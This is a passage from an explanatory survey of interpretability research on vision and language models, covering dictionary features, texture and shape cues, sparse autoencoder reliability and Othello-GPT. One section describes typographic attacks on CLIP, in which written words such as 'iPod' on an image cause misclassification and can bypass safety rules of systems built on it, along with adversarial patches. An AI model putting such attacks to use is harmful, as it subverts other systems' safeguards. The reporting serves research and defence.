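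CLIP's captions name things, so its concept-like features might simply come from the text. DINOv2, a model from Meta, is a useful check because it learned from images without labels or captions. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, extracted 32,000 dictionary features from it, using 1.4 million images. They then fitted linear probes for three tasks and calculated how much each feature contributes to a probe's output:

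$$\text{importance}_{i,c} = \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,(d_i \cdot w_c)$$

Here z is the strength of feature i, d is its direction, and w holds the probe's weights for answer c. If a feature has an average strength of 0.5 and its direction has a dot product of 2 with the weights for "rabbit", it adds 1 to the average rabbit score.

The three tasks drew on different features. For marking out objects, the 50 most important features all respond along outlines, such as the edge of an ear or a tower. For estimating depth, many respond to one of three cues: converging lines, shadows, or changes in fine detail. Fel and colleagues separated these cues by editing images to weaken some while preserving others, which is a stronger test than looking at examples. For naming objects, the important features include whole objects and their parts, so a model can develop features that people have words for without being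 trained on text. However, the importance scores measure how much each feature matters to probes that researchers added afterwards, so they show which features DINOv2 makes available rather than which ones it uses.

### Texture, shape and the cues that classifiers depend on

A classifier may have a feature for a dog's head and still base most of its answer on something else. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair. They made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another. People tended to name the shape, while convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, tended to name the texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks have a built-in bias towards texture.

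*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this and identifies several faults in the experiment's design. The "texture" taken from the chair also included its colours and parts of its outline. Style transfer spread it over the background as well as the boat, which gave the network more texture to detect. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. More fundamentally, a network may classify by texture when the two cues conflict because the texture is more prominent, even if it relies mainly on shape in ordinary photographs.

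Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes such as parts of objects. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the same 800 images into 16 everyday categories. Each person saw only one version of each picture, for a fifth of a second.

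The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
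| CLIP (ViT version) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling small squares of an image leaves its texture almost intact, yet the ResNet50 with basic training kept only 27.6% of its accuracy (second row). A network that needed only texture should have kept most of its accuracy, so this one depends on local shape as well. The same design with modern training kept 61.8%, so the architecture alone doesn't explain this dependence. Training doesn't always remove it, though. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24.0%.

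The "texture reduced" column is harder to interpret. By the team's measurements, the filter left about half of a picture's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of its shape. Accuracy may have stayed high under the filter partly because the filter removed less. Shuffling also adds straight edges that no natural photograph has, which could lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. A ResNet50 had classified most of the pictures with high confidence, so harder pictures might give different results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these networks don't rely almost entirely on texture, but weaker evidence that texture matters less to them than shape.

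The balance also depends on what the images show. In further tests with ResNet50, networks that classified aerial and satellite images lost a lot of accuracy when texture was reduced, which makes sense for categories like fields and housing. Several networks for medical images depended heavily on colour. Earlier studies that Burgert and colleagues review found that changing the training images reduced texture bias more than changing the architecture did. They also found that neither texture bias nor shape bias reliably predicts how well a model copes with new data.

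The CLIP model in the table comes closest to people on all four tests. That fits with the wide coverage of CLIP's units. But similar scores don't prove that CLIP and people use the same cues, because both could lose a quarter of their accuracy by getting different pictures wrong.

### Attacks that people can see

CLIP's units respond to written words, so an attacker can activate them by writing on an image or object. OpenAI describes a finance unit that responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog activates this unit, and CLIP then classifies the dog as a piggy bank. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat". The Decoder reported that a handwritten note similarly made CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. These typographic attacks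 still worked four years later. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) describes added text that causes misclassification and bypasses the safety rules of larger systems built on such models.

This weakness comes from the same breadth that makes the units look like concepts. A person also connects the word "iPod" with the device, but doesn't mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for one. In CLIP, the word and the object both raise the same score, so the score alone doesn't show which one is in the image.

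However, as with the dog relabelled "ostrich", the new answer doesn't show that the network failed to detect the animal. CLIP also had to choose from a list that had no label for "a meerkat with writing on it".

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for visible patches that would change a classifier's answer when pasted into many different pictures. The classifier was an ordinary ResNet50, which does not learn from text. A patch optimised pixel by pixel to make it label bees as flies contained high-frequency patterns and no recognisable objects. The team therefore searched through the internal activations of an image generator instead, because this produces patches with more coherent shapes. The new bee-to-fly patches showed coloured circles.

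Casper and colleagues tested whether the circles in the patches, rather than some hidden pattern, fooled the classifier. They pasted in a natural picture with coloured circles, a traffic light. In one bee photograph, this changed the classifier's output from 55% "bee" to 97% "fly". The traffic light has circles like those in the patches but did not come from the search, so this is good evidence that visible properties of the patches matter.

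It is less clear how often the trick works. The team tried up to ten natural patches to find a good one, then displayed the six pictures, out of 50 from the starting category, in which the pasted object had the largest effect. The effect also depends on what else is in the picture. The team saw little that looked like a traffic light in images generated to activate the "fly" output as strongly as possible. Coloured circles seem to increase the "fly" output when they appear alongside a bee, but perhaps not otherwise.

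In a separate test, the patches were far more effective than ordinary pictures of the target. Pasting a small natural image of the target category into another photograph produced an average confidence of 0.24% in that category. When the team printed their ten best patches and photographed them next to everyday objects, average confidence was 31%, though it varied widely.

A feature in a network can be easy to name and still be poor evidence for an answer, as a coloured circle is for a fly. OpenAI found a CLIP unit for the Middle East that is also associated with terrorism. The name "Middle East" fits much of what activates the unit, but a later layer that uses its output may link a photograph of an ordinary street in the region with violence. Naming a feature doesn't establish what else activates it or which answers it supports.

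### How far to trust a feature's label

Researchers usually name a feature after the images that activate it most. In a data set of 1.4 million images, the top twenty are one image in 70,000, so a label based on them can easily be too narrow. The top images for CLIP's Trump unit would justify the name "Donald Trump", but the unit also responds, more weakly, to his colleagues. Someone who saw only the piggy banks that activate the finance unit would miss its response to dollar signs, which the attack uses. According to the credits of Goh and colleagues' article, some units also behave distinctly differently at medium and strong activation, so the top images may not even be a good guide to the middle of the range.

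Labels can also be too broad. For several animals, one of the three most important features for Fel and colleagues' classification probe is active almost everywhere in the picture except on the animal. A map of where it is active would suggest the label "background". But when the researchers removed a rabbit from the picture and left the background, the feature's activity disappeared. They call these "Elsewhere" features, because each one responds to the surroundings only if the animal is somewhere in the picture. A researcher who trusted the map might wrongly conclude that the probe identifies rabbits by the grass around them.

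Another problem is that one feature may cover only part of a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that a sparse autoencoder may split a continuous property, such as colour, among many features that each respond to part of the range. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who examines one of these features alone may see no meaning in it or invent a false one. Their evidence comes from a language model, but Fel and colleagues suspect that DINOv2 also stores concepts as regions around typical examples rather than as single directions.

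Some methods look at what a feature does instead of what activates it. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* traces how each unit affects the output through later layers and describes the unit in words that match this effect. For any one unit, the effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images. A label can also serve as a prediction about new pictures, as "coloured circles" did in the traffic-light test. If "finance" is the right name for a CLIP unit, the unit should respond to a stock-market chart and a foreign banknote, but not to a ceramic pig with no coin slot.

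## What the features of language models respond to

Some labels are easier to check in text than in photographs. Checking a label like "finance" against millions of photographs is hard because somebody has to decide which ones count as finance. A program can compare the label "Arabic script" with a feature's activity on millions of words, because Unicode gives every character a number and the Arabic script its own ranges of numbers.

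### From activating text to a label and an intervention

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied features in a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 dictionary features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 units. Most of the original units were hard to label. One, for example, responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

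One dictionary feature was active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu text, which suggested the label "Arabic script". Only 0.13% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. This share rises with the feature's strength, from 25% when it is barely active to 98% above a strength of 5. In a random sample, the feature was inactive on five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), although a second Arabic feature was active on all five. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's strength correlated at 0.74 with a computed score for Arabic script.

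The team then tested how the feature affects the model's output. They multiplied the feature's direction by the output weights to find which next tokens it makes more likely. The clearest group was pieces of Arabic characters. When they removed the feature from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed strength, the model produced Arabic text instead of continuing to count. The autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, so its training did not guarantee these effects on the output.

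Bricken and his co-authors chose this feature because it was easy to check. For a fairer sample, one of them scored how interpretable 162 features and units were at different levels of activity, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The result would be more convincing if the scorer had come from outside the team.

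A feature could also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. To check this, the team shuffled the numbers in each of the model's weight matrices and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the team could make little sense of the others. The original features therefore depend on something the model learned in training.

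### Testing a broader label in a larger model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. One feature responds most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It was the most active feature on average when the model read the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When the team held the feature at ten times its maximum strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

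Templeton and colleagues concluded that another feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, after comparing inputs that did and did not activate it. It was active on a short Python program with a variable misspelled as "rihgt" and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence but active on division by zero and invalid inputs, which involve no misspelling, so it was not a feature for typing errors either. They suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

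When they held this feature at three times its maximum while the model processed correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set the feature to a large negative value, the model processed the faulty program and predicted the result the correct program would have given. Both effects are consistent with the feature's label, but neither setting occurs in ordinary use. Removing a feature where it is naturally active, as Bricken's team did, is a less extreme way to test what it normally does.

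The tests also measure false alarms better than misses. Templeton and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to check whether the text that activated a feature matched its label. They found it much harder to measure how often a feature fails to activate on matching text, because collecting an unbiased sample of text about a concept is difficult. So for most of these features, we don't know how much of the matching text activates them, which we need to know before we can say they match a human concept.

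### Different seeds and different features

An autoencoder starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learned different features. If a dictionary simply listed the model's own features, the seed should make little difference.

Bricken's team, by contrast, had found features that matched closely across seeds. They trained two small transformers from different seeds, trained an autoencoder on each, and searched the second dictionary for the closest match to a feature in the first. The correlation was 0.91 for the Arabic feature, 0.92 for both the Hebrew and DNA sequence features, and 0.85 for the feature that responds to base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). But the team had picked those four features by hand, and they all respond to very distinctive kinds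 of text. Both findings could hold if some features recur in nearly every dictionary while many others depend on the seed.

Autoencoders trained on the same language model with different random seeds learn different dictionaries of features. Since the model is the same each time, these differences can't come from what it represents. Finding a feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has a matching part, unless the feature also appears in others.

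### Splitting and absorption

The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 in a small dictionary and three in a larger one, including one that responds to single digits inside base64 text. Another of their dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly respond to the word "the", each in a different context. Researchers call this splitting. It means that a model has no fixed number of features for base64, but each of the parts can still have a sensible label.

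Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described, is harder to notice. A general feature goes silent on some of its own cases because a more specific feature has taken them over. The sparsity penalty rewards this. Suppose that a text about tennis rackets has a strength of 1 along a "tennis" direction t and a strength of 1 along a "racket" direction r, at right angles to t. The autoencoder can reconstruct the vector in two ways:

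$$h = 1\cdot t + 1\cdot r \qquad\text{or}\qquad h = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{t+r}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both reconstructions are exact. The first uses two dictionary features and adds 2λ to the loss, while the second uses one combined feature and adds about 1.41λ. If every text about rackets is also about tennis, the combined feature gives a lower loss for all of them, and the separate "tennis" feature responds only to tennis texts that don't mention rackets.

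Someone who used that dictionary feature to find texts about tennis would miss every text about rackets. The model's activation vector still contains tennis at full strength, since the dot product of t and h is 1, and a linear probe could detect it.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, examined how far absorption disturbs the relation between general and specific features. People generally take it that whatever is a tennis racket has to do with tennis. If features followed the same order, a specific feature would hardly ever be active without the general one above it. The team measures this as

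$$P(\text{general feature active} \mid \text{specific feature active})$$

Absorption lowers this number. In a milder form, the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens, so the team also measures the correlation between their strengths. They then compare the specific features under the same general one, which should resemble each other, and measure how often a general feature comes with at least one specific feature.

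The measures were applied to several types of autoencoder trained on visual data. The features offered a reasonable basis for hierarchies, but good hierarchical structure was hard to obtain, and both forms of absorption systematically made it worse. Language models may differ, although the sparsity penalty creates the same incentive for absorption in them. Because the measures don't need a reference hierarchy made by people, a dictionary could score well on most of them with a neat hierarchy of patterns that nobody would recognise. A good score would therefore be only partial evidence that the features are organised the way people would organise them.

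### A theory in which some features are stable

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that seed dependence and splitting don't show that there are no true features. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and also assume that each input uses only a few of the directions, whose strengths can be recovered from the activation vector. They call these directions atoms. They prove that if the model's inputs combine the atoms in enough different ways, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer features per input. A dictionary with fewer features in total needs at least twice as many at once for some input.

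Their example is someone who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a pavement. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent one word for the pair. But to describe a tree alone, they would have to combine it with a second word meaning "without the pavement". The vocabulary would be no larger with separate words for "tree" and "pavement", and some descriptions would be shorter. Separate words are better here because trees and pavements sometimes occur apart, which did not happen with the rackets.

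The theory's main result is that when a dictionary is too small to hold every atom, a well-trained autoencoder with suitable sparsity recovers the most common atoms first, and a larger one recovers those plus some rarer ones. Two dictionaries could then share the common atoms and differ in the rest. A general feature that disappears when a dictionary grows should return when the dictionary grows further, since a big enough dictionary has room for both the general feature and the specific ones.

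Peng and colleagues tested three predictions with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features of a small dictionary reappear in every larger one | About 70% of the features at size 4,096 had matches at all five larger sizes |
| Dictionaries trained on different data share features | Pairs of dictionaries shared 26% to 59%; for principal component analysis, an older method, the figure was mostly 0% and at most 15% |
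| Large dictionaries contain general and specific features together | In hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes |

Some general features disappeared at middle dictionary sizes and came back at larger ones, which wouldn't be expected if features only ever got finer. This is good evidence that part of a dictionary is stable, but weaker evidence for atoms inside the model, because a topic that stands out in almost any collection of text could also produce a stable feature. Both models in the test were also embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector and don't write anything. About 30% of the features at size 4,096 did not persist, so a researcher still can't tell from one dictionary whether a particular feature is stable.

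### Random dictionaries as a baseline

If the features in a trained dictionary are meaningful, they should do better on tests than features from a dictionary that learned much less. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) checked this by freezing either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. The partly frozen autoencoders performed about as well as fully trained ones on two common kinds of test: predicting a property from a few features, and changing the model's output by editing features. This summary follows the account in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026).

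A score that random values can match is no evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own features, though people often take a good score on either test as a sign that it has.

Bricken's control shuffled the language model's weights and trained the autoencoder normally. It supports the claim that the features depend on what the model learned, but it doesn't address the objection. Korznikov's baselines keep the trained model and randomise part of the autoencoder, so they test whether learning the dictionary helped. The evidence for the Arabic feature is harder to dismiss, since it includes a false-alarm rate at every activation level, effects on the output that match the label, and a counterpart in a second model. The evidence is much weaker for a feature that has only a plausible label and a high average score for its dictionary.

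The objection is no reason to think the model lacks these concepts. If researchers can read or edit a property through partly random features, the activations must contain information about it.

### Concepts that lie on curves

The methods described so far all look for single directions. Engels and colleagues found that a language model can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which fits the way they repeat. Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements of days, colours, ages and temperatures in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether the model uses these arrangements, they moved its activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the answers changed smoothly along the way, which suggests that the arrangement affects the output.

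An autoencoder can describe such a circle with a few directions that together span its plane and are reused, in different proportions, for every day. Or it can divide the circle among many features, perhaps one for each day. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders tend to mix the two, dividing some stretches too finely and covering others several times. In artificial data with known shapes, small groups of features described the shapes best when about four features were active at a time, and did worse with fewer or more. How well a dictionary describes a curve therefore depends partly on this number, which the researcher controls.

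Curves can also make steering unreliable. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, 51.4° apart, and each has its own feature. A researcher starts from Wednesday and adds the Thursday direction at strength 1. The new point is halfway between the two days in angle, but its distance from the centre is 2 × cos(25.7°), or about 1.8. No day is that far out, so the later layers receive a vector unlike their usual inputs. To move along the circle from Wednesday to Thursday, the researcher would have to reduce the Wednesday feature while increasing the Thursday feature.

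Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several complaints about autoencoders. Many different sets of features can cover the same circle, so training with different seeds may produce different dictionaries that are equally good. They conclude that such failures often reflect a mismatch between single directions and the model's geometry rather than failures of the models. That is plausible for days and colours, but less obviously so for a feature like "errors in code", which has no natural order that a curve could represent.

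The circle is also hard to reconcile with the theory of atoms. Peng and colleagues require that no atom in a small set be a mixture of the others, with negative amounts allowed, so that the atoms' strengths can be recovered. Seven directions in a plane break that rule, because mixing any two of them can give a third. So if a model stores the days this way, they can't be seven atoms.

Some information may not fit a list of concepts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that adding up the concepts "actor", "see" and "chef" gives the same total whoever does the seeing. They propose that models bind each word to a role, such as subject or object, and add up the bound pairs. For sentences like "the actor will see the chef", a formula of this kind accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activations of three language models.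 Having a separate feature for every combination, such as "actor as subject", also works for short sentences with a fixed form, but the number of features would soon become enormous.

### Describing a feature by its effects

A label based on activating text leaves open what the feature does next. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read part of the answer from the weights, without running any text through the model. A language model has a vector for every token at its input and another at its output. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the two scores for feature i and token t are

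$$\text{recognition} = e_i \cdot w_t, \qquad \text{prediction} = d_i \cdot u_t$$

where e holds the encoder's weights for the feature, d is the feature's direction, and w and u are the token's input and output vectors. A high first score means that the token tends to activate the feature. A high second score means that the feature makes the token more likely to come next.

Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its ten top tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passes, in Google's Gemma-2-9B, has top tokens that include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". By the prediction score, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models pass. That share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, hardly any early features pass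 by the prediction score, but over half pass in the last layer. By the recognition score, many early features pass, but almost none do after the first third of the network. Giving each feature a single label based on the text that activates it would hide this difference between recognising words and helping to produce them.

To check the scores against real behaviour, Liu and Deng removed 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text where it was most active. They compared each removal with that of a non-semantic feature of equal size at the same position. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect on its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, which confirms that the weights predict what happens in actual runs. The non-semantic features may still affect different tokens, or influence which earlier words the next layer draws on.

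Hoang and colleagues asked whether a feature has the same effect every time. They removed a feature from the reconstructed activations in many different texts and recorded how the scores for the next token changed:

$$\Delta = \text{scores without the feature} - \text{scores with the feature}$$

If a feature pushed the model towards one particular answer, all these changes would point in roughly the same direction. This was rare in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The effects of features connected with stored facts, such as which country a city is in, often varied in only a few ways. The effects of features connected with operations on the text, such as copying, mostly pointed in many different directions.

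A feature that promotes different words in different texts isn't necessarily defective. In the copying task, the model reads a string of random words in which a phrase is followed by "enlarged". When the phrase appears again, the model should answer "enlarged", but in the next text the right answer is a different random word. A feature that helps with copying will therefore make a different word more likely each time, even though its role stays the same. Such a feature could have a clear label and matter to the output, yet give a researcher no fixed direction for steering.

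To find the features that represent a city's country, the researchers searched for the smallest set they could use to replace one city's country with another's. The search selected 12,900 of about 65,500 features in one autoencoder, and 2,828 and 3,654 in two others of the same size. It may not have found the smallest possible set, but these counts give little support to the idea that each concept has one feature.

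### Whether the model or only the dictionary lacks the concept

A model may represent a concept even if a researcher finds no feature for it in the dictionary. The concept may be split across several features, lie on a curve, or be absorbed by more specific features. It may also lie in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues reported that their autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation, which leaves up to 35% outside every dictionary feature. They also found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, so a model will seem to lack many rare concepts if the dictionary is small, even if the autoencoder is good.

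In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give a direct example of a standard autoencoder missing concepts that the model had. They trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to answer six kinds of question about invented people, such as where someone was born or went to university. For each kind, they compared how much information about it the autoencoder's best and second-best features carried. The difference was 0.000 in all six cases, so no feature stood out for any of the concepts.

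They then continued to train the autoencoder, using labelled examples to tie each kind of question to its own feature. When they swapped one of these features for another, the language model's answer changed as intended in 94.8% of cases. Because the language model was frozen during this training, it must already have contained usable information about the six concepts. But the one-to-one match between features and concepts came from the labels, and Yang and colleagues say the model itself may organise the concepts differently. The experiment shows that a concept can be present in a model even when no feature in the dictionary represents it, at least in a small model that had just been trained on these questions.

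Showing that a model lacks a concept requires evidence that doesn't depend on a particular dictionary. Bricken and colleagues give a simple case in which training favours a unit that mixes two properties over a unit that responds to only one. A model has a single unit that is either on or off, and each input has one of four equally common properties, A, B, C or D, each followed by a different token. If the unit is on only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly for A and has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

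After such training, the unit gives the same reading for A and B, so no probe or autoencoder could separate them, and the model's answers don't either. In a large model, the corresponding evidence would be that several kinds of probe fail at every layer and the model can't tell the cases apart in its answers. Such failures would count against the concept itself, whereas features that change with the random seed, absorbed cases and good scores for random features mostly count against the tool.

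## What accounts of the models' work imply about their features

People often infer what a model's features must be like from an account of what the model does, without examining the features. The best-known argument of this kind is that developers train a language model only to predict the next word, so its features can only be statistics about words.

### Four accounts and their predictions

On one account, language models reproduce the statistics of text. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) traces this view to Bender and Koller, who argued in 2020 that training on sequences is inherently limiting. It also cites a 2021 paper by Bender and others on the dangers of spurious correlations. On this view, a model may perform well by memorising "surface statistics", correlations that don't reflect how the text was produced. Its features should then respond to words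 that tend to occur together, and none should represent the situation the words describe.

Li's group favours another account, in which a model that predicts text about something comes to represent the state of the thing itself. If so, some features should vary with that state, and editing them should change the output as a real change of state would.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models combine many narrow heuristics. If they are right, each feature should respond to a limited pattern, and no part of the network should carry out a general method.

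In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that different kinds of networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis predicts that a good vision model and a good language model will treat the same things as similar.

These accounts can overlap. A model could keep track of a situation by means of many narrow heuristics, for example.

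### What the training objective leaves open

In its basic form, training a language model means reducing this loss:

$$L(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log f(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here f(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the token y that actually follows the text x. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities on the training text have the same loss, however different their internal features are.

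The objective is therefore only one of three things to consider. The others are the function the network computes, including its outputs for text absent from the training data, and the mechanism, meaning the internal steps that compute the function. Suppose the objective is to complete sums such as "23 + 45 =". Many functions give the right answers for the sums in the training data but differ on other sums. Even if the network correctly adds every pair of numbers below 1,000, it could use a table of a million answers, carry digits, or use some other method, and each mechanism would need different features.

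The argument from the training objective therefore also has to assume that training can only produce networks that predict text by storing correlations between words. Perhaps only some networks work this way, and knowing the objective isn't enough to tell which ones do.

The reverse argument, that a model must have human concepts because it performs as well as people do, has a similar gap. Performance constrains the model's function only on the inputs tested, so the conclusion also requires assuming that no other features would work equally well.

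Huh and colleagues give three reasons why good models might end up with similar features: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. But they accept that a system built for a single purpose may do well with shortcuts. Their reasons don't show that the best representation would consist of human concepts.

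### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the sequence of squares, not the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The team then chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the model could not have been reciting memorised games.

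The team next trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Two-layer probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when the network had random weights.

To find out whether the model uses this information, the team chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed. They then let the model continue and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves and missed legal moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if it had kept predicting moves for the old board. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

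The unreachable positions are the strongest evidence against the surface-statistics account. No training game contained them, so correlations between moves in those games give little reason to expect the model to answer correctly. The edits also changed the model's own predictions to fit the new board, not just the probe's output.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the board is linearly represented if its squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty". They could then control the model's moves with simple vector arithmetic. Li's linear probes had failed because they used the labels "black", "white" and "empty". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board.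 *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) both treat Othello-GPT as evidence that prediction can produce more than surface statistics.

Defenders of the surface-statistics account can reply that Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves determine the board exactly and the board determines which moves are legal. Ordinary text rarely determines the situation it describes so completely, and Li and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to it.

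There is also evidence that such models don't use the whole board when they learn something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained Othello models further on a few examples. A model that relied on the board should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer first trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike, about the same as one without that training (0.708). It scored 0.624 for telling different boards apart, lower than the other model's 0.843. When the team trained models to output the board itself, the boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. They concluded that the models often recover only "enough of" the board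 to determine which moves are legal.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. If a probe is wrong about 1.7% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about a third of the time. Li's edits were also scored only on legal moves, so a model that tracked only what it needed to determine legality could have passed. There is good evidence that Othello-GPT represents squares and uses those representations to predict moves, but much weaker evidence that it has a complete model of the board that it can use for other tasks.

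### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues found a larger gap between prediction and understanding in a model of planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of positions of the planets and their sun. The model's predictions of positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

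The simulation followed Newton's law, in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The team trained the model further to predict this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). For comparison, they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search found the correct law every time.

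This clearly shows that a model can perform well without having learned human concepts. Vafa and colleagues compare the model to Johannes Kepler, who predicted orbits from geometric patterns such as ellipses before Newton explained them with forces. The model's features may still be general patterns, as an ellipse is, rather than a list of coincidences.

An unfair test could explain at most part of the result, because three of the five formulas leave out distance as well as the planet's mass. The test could be called unfair because calculating the force requires the planet's mass, which a model that only predicts positions has little reason to represent. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, since a heavier planet needs a proportionally stronger pull to follow the same path.

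Another reply is that the experiment shows what the model learns easily with further training, not what its activations contain. Vafa and colleagues chose this kind of test because a probe may find several kinds of information without showing which one the model uses. Their result is therefore evidence that the model lacks a reusable concept of force, but its activations may still contain something closely related, such as acceleration. They also cite earlier work in which a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, recovered the law of gravity, so their result may not hold for every design.

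### Subtraction by many narrow rules

Vafa's team suspect that their models rely on separate heuristics for separate tasks. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics directly by examining how four language models do arithmetic. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one part at a time with those from another prompt, to see which parts affect the answer. In Llama3-8B, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In each later layer, about 200 units, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough.

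Most of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important units to such patterns. Together, units like these can produce an exact answer that none of them gives alone. If one unit raises the scores of answers from 150 to 160 and another raises the scores of answers that end in 8, 158 gets the highest score.

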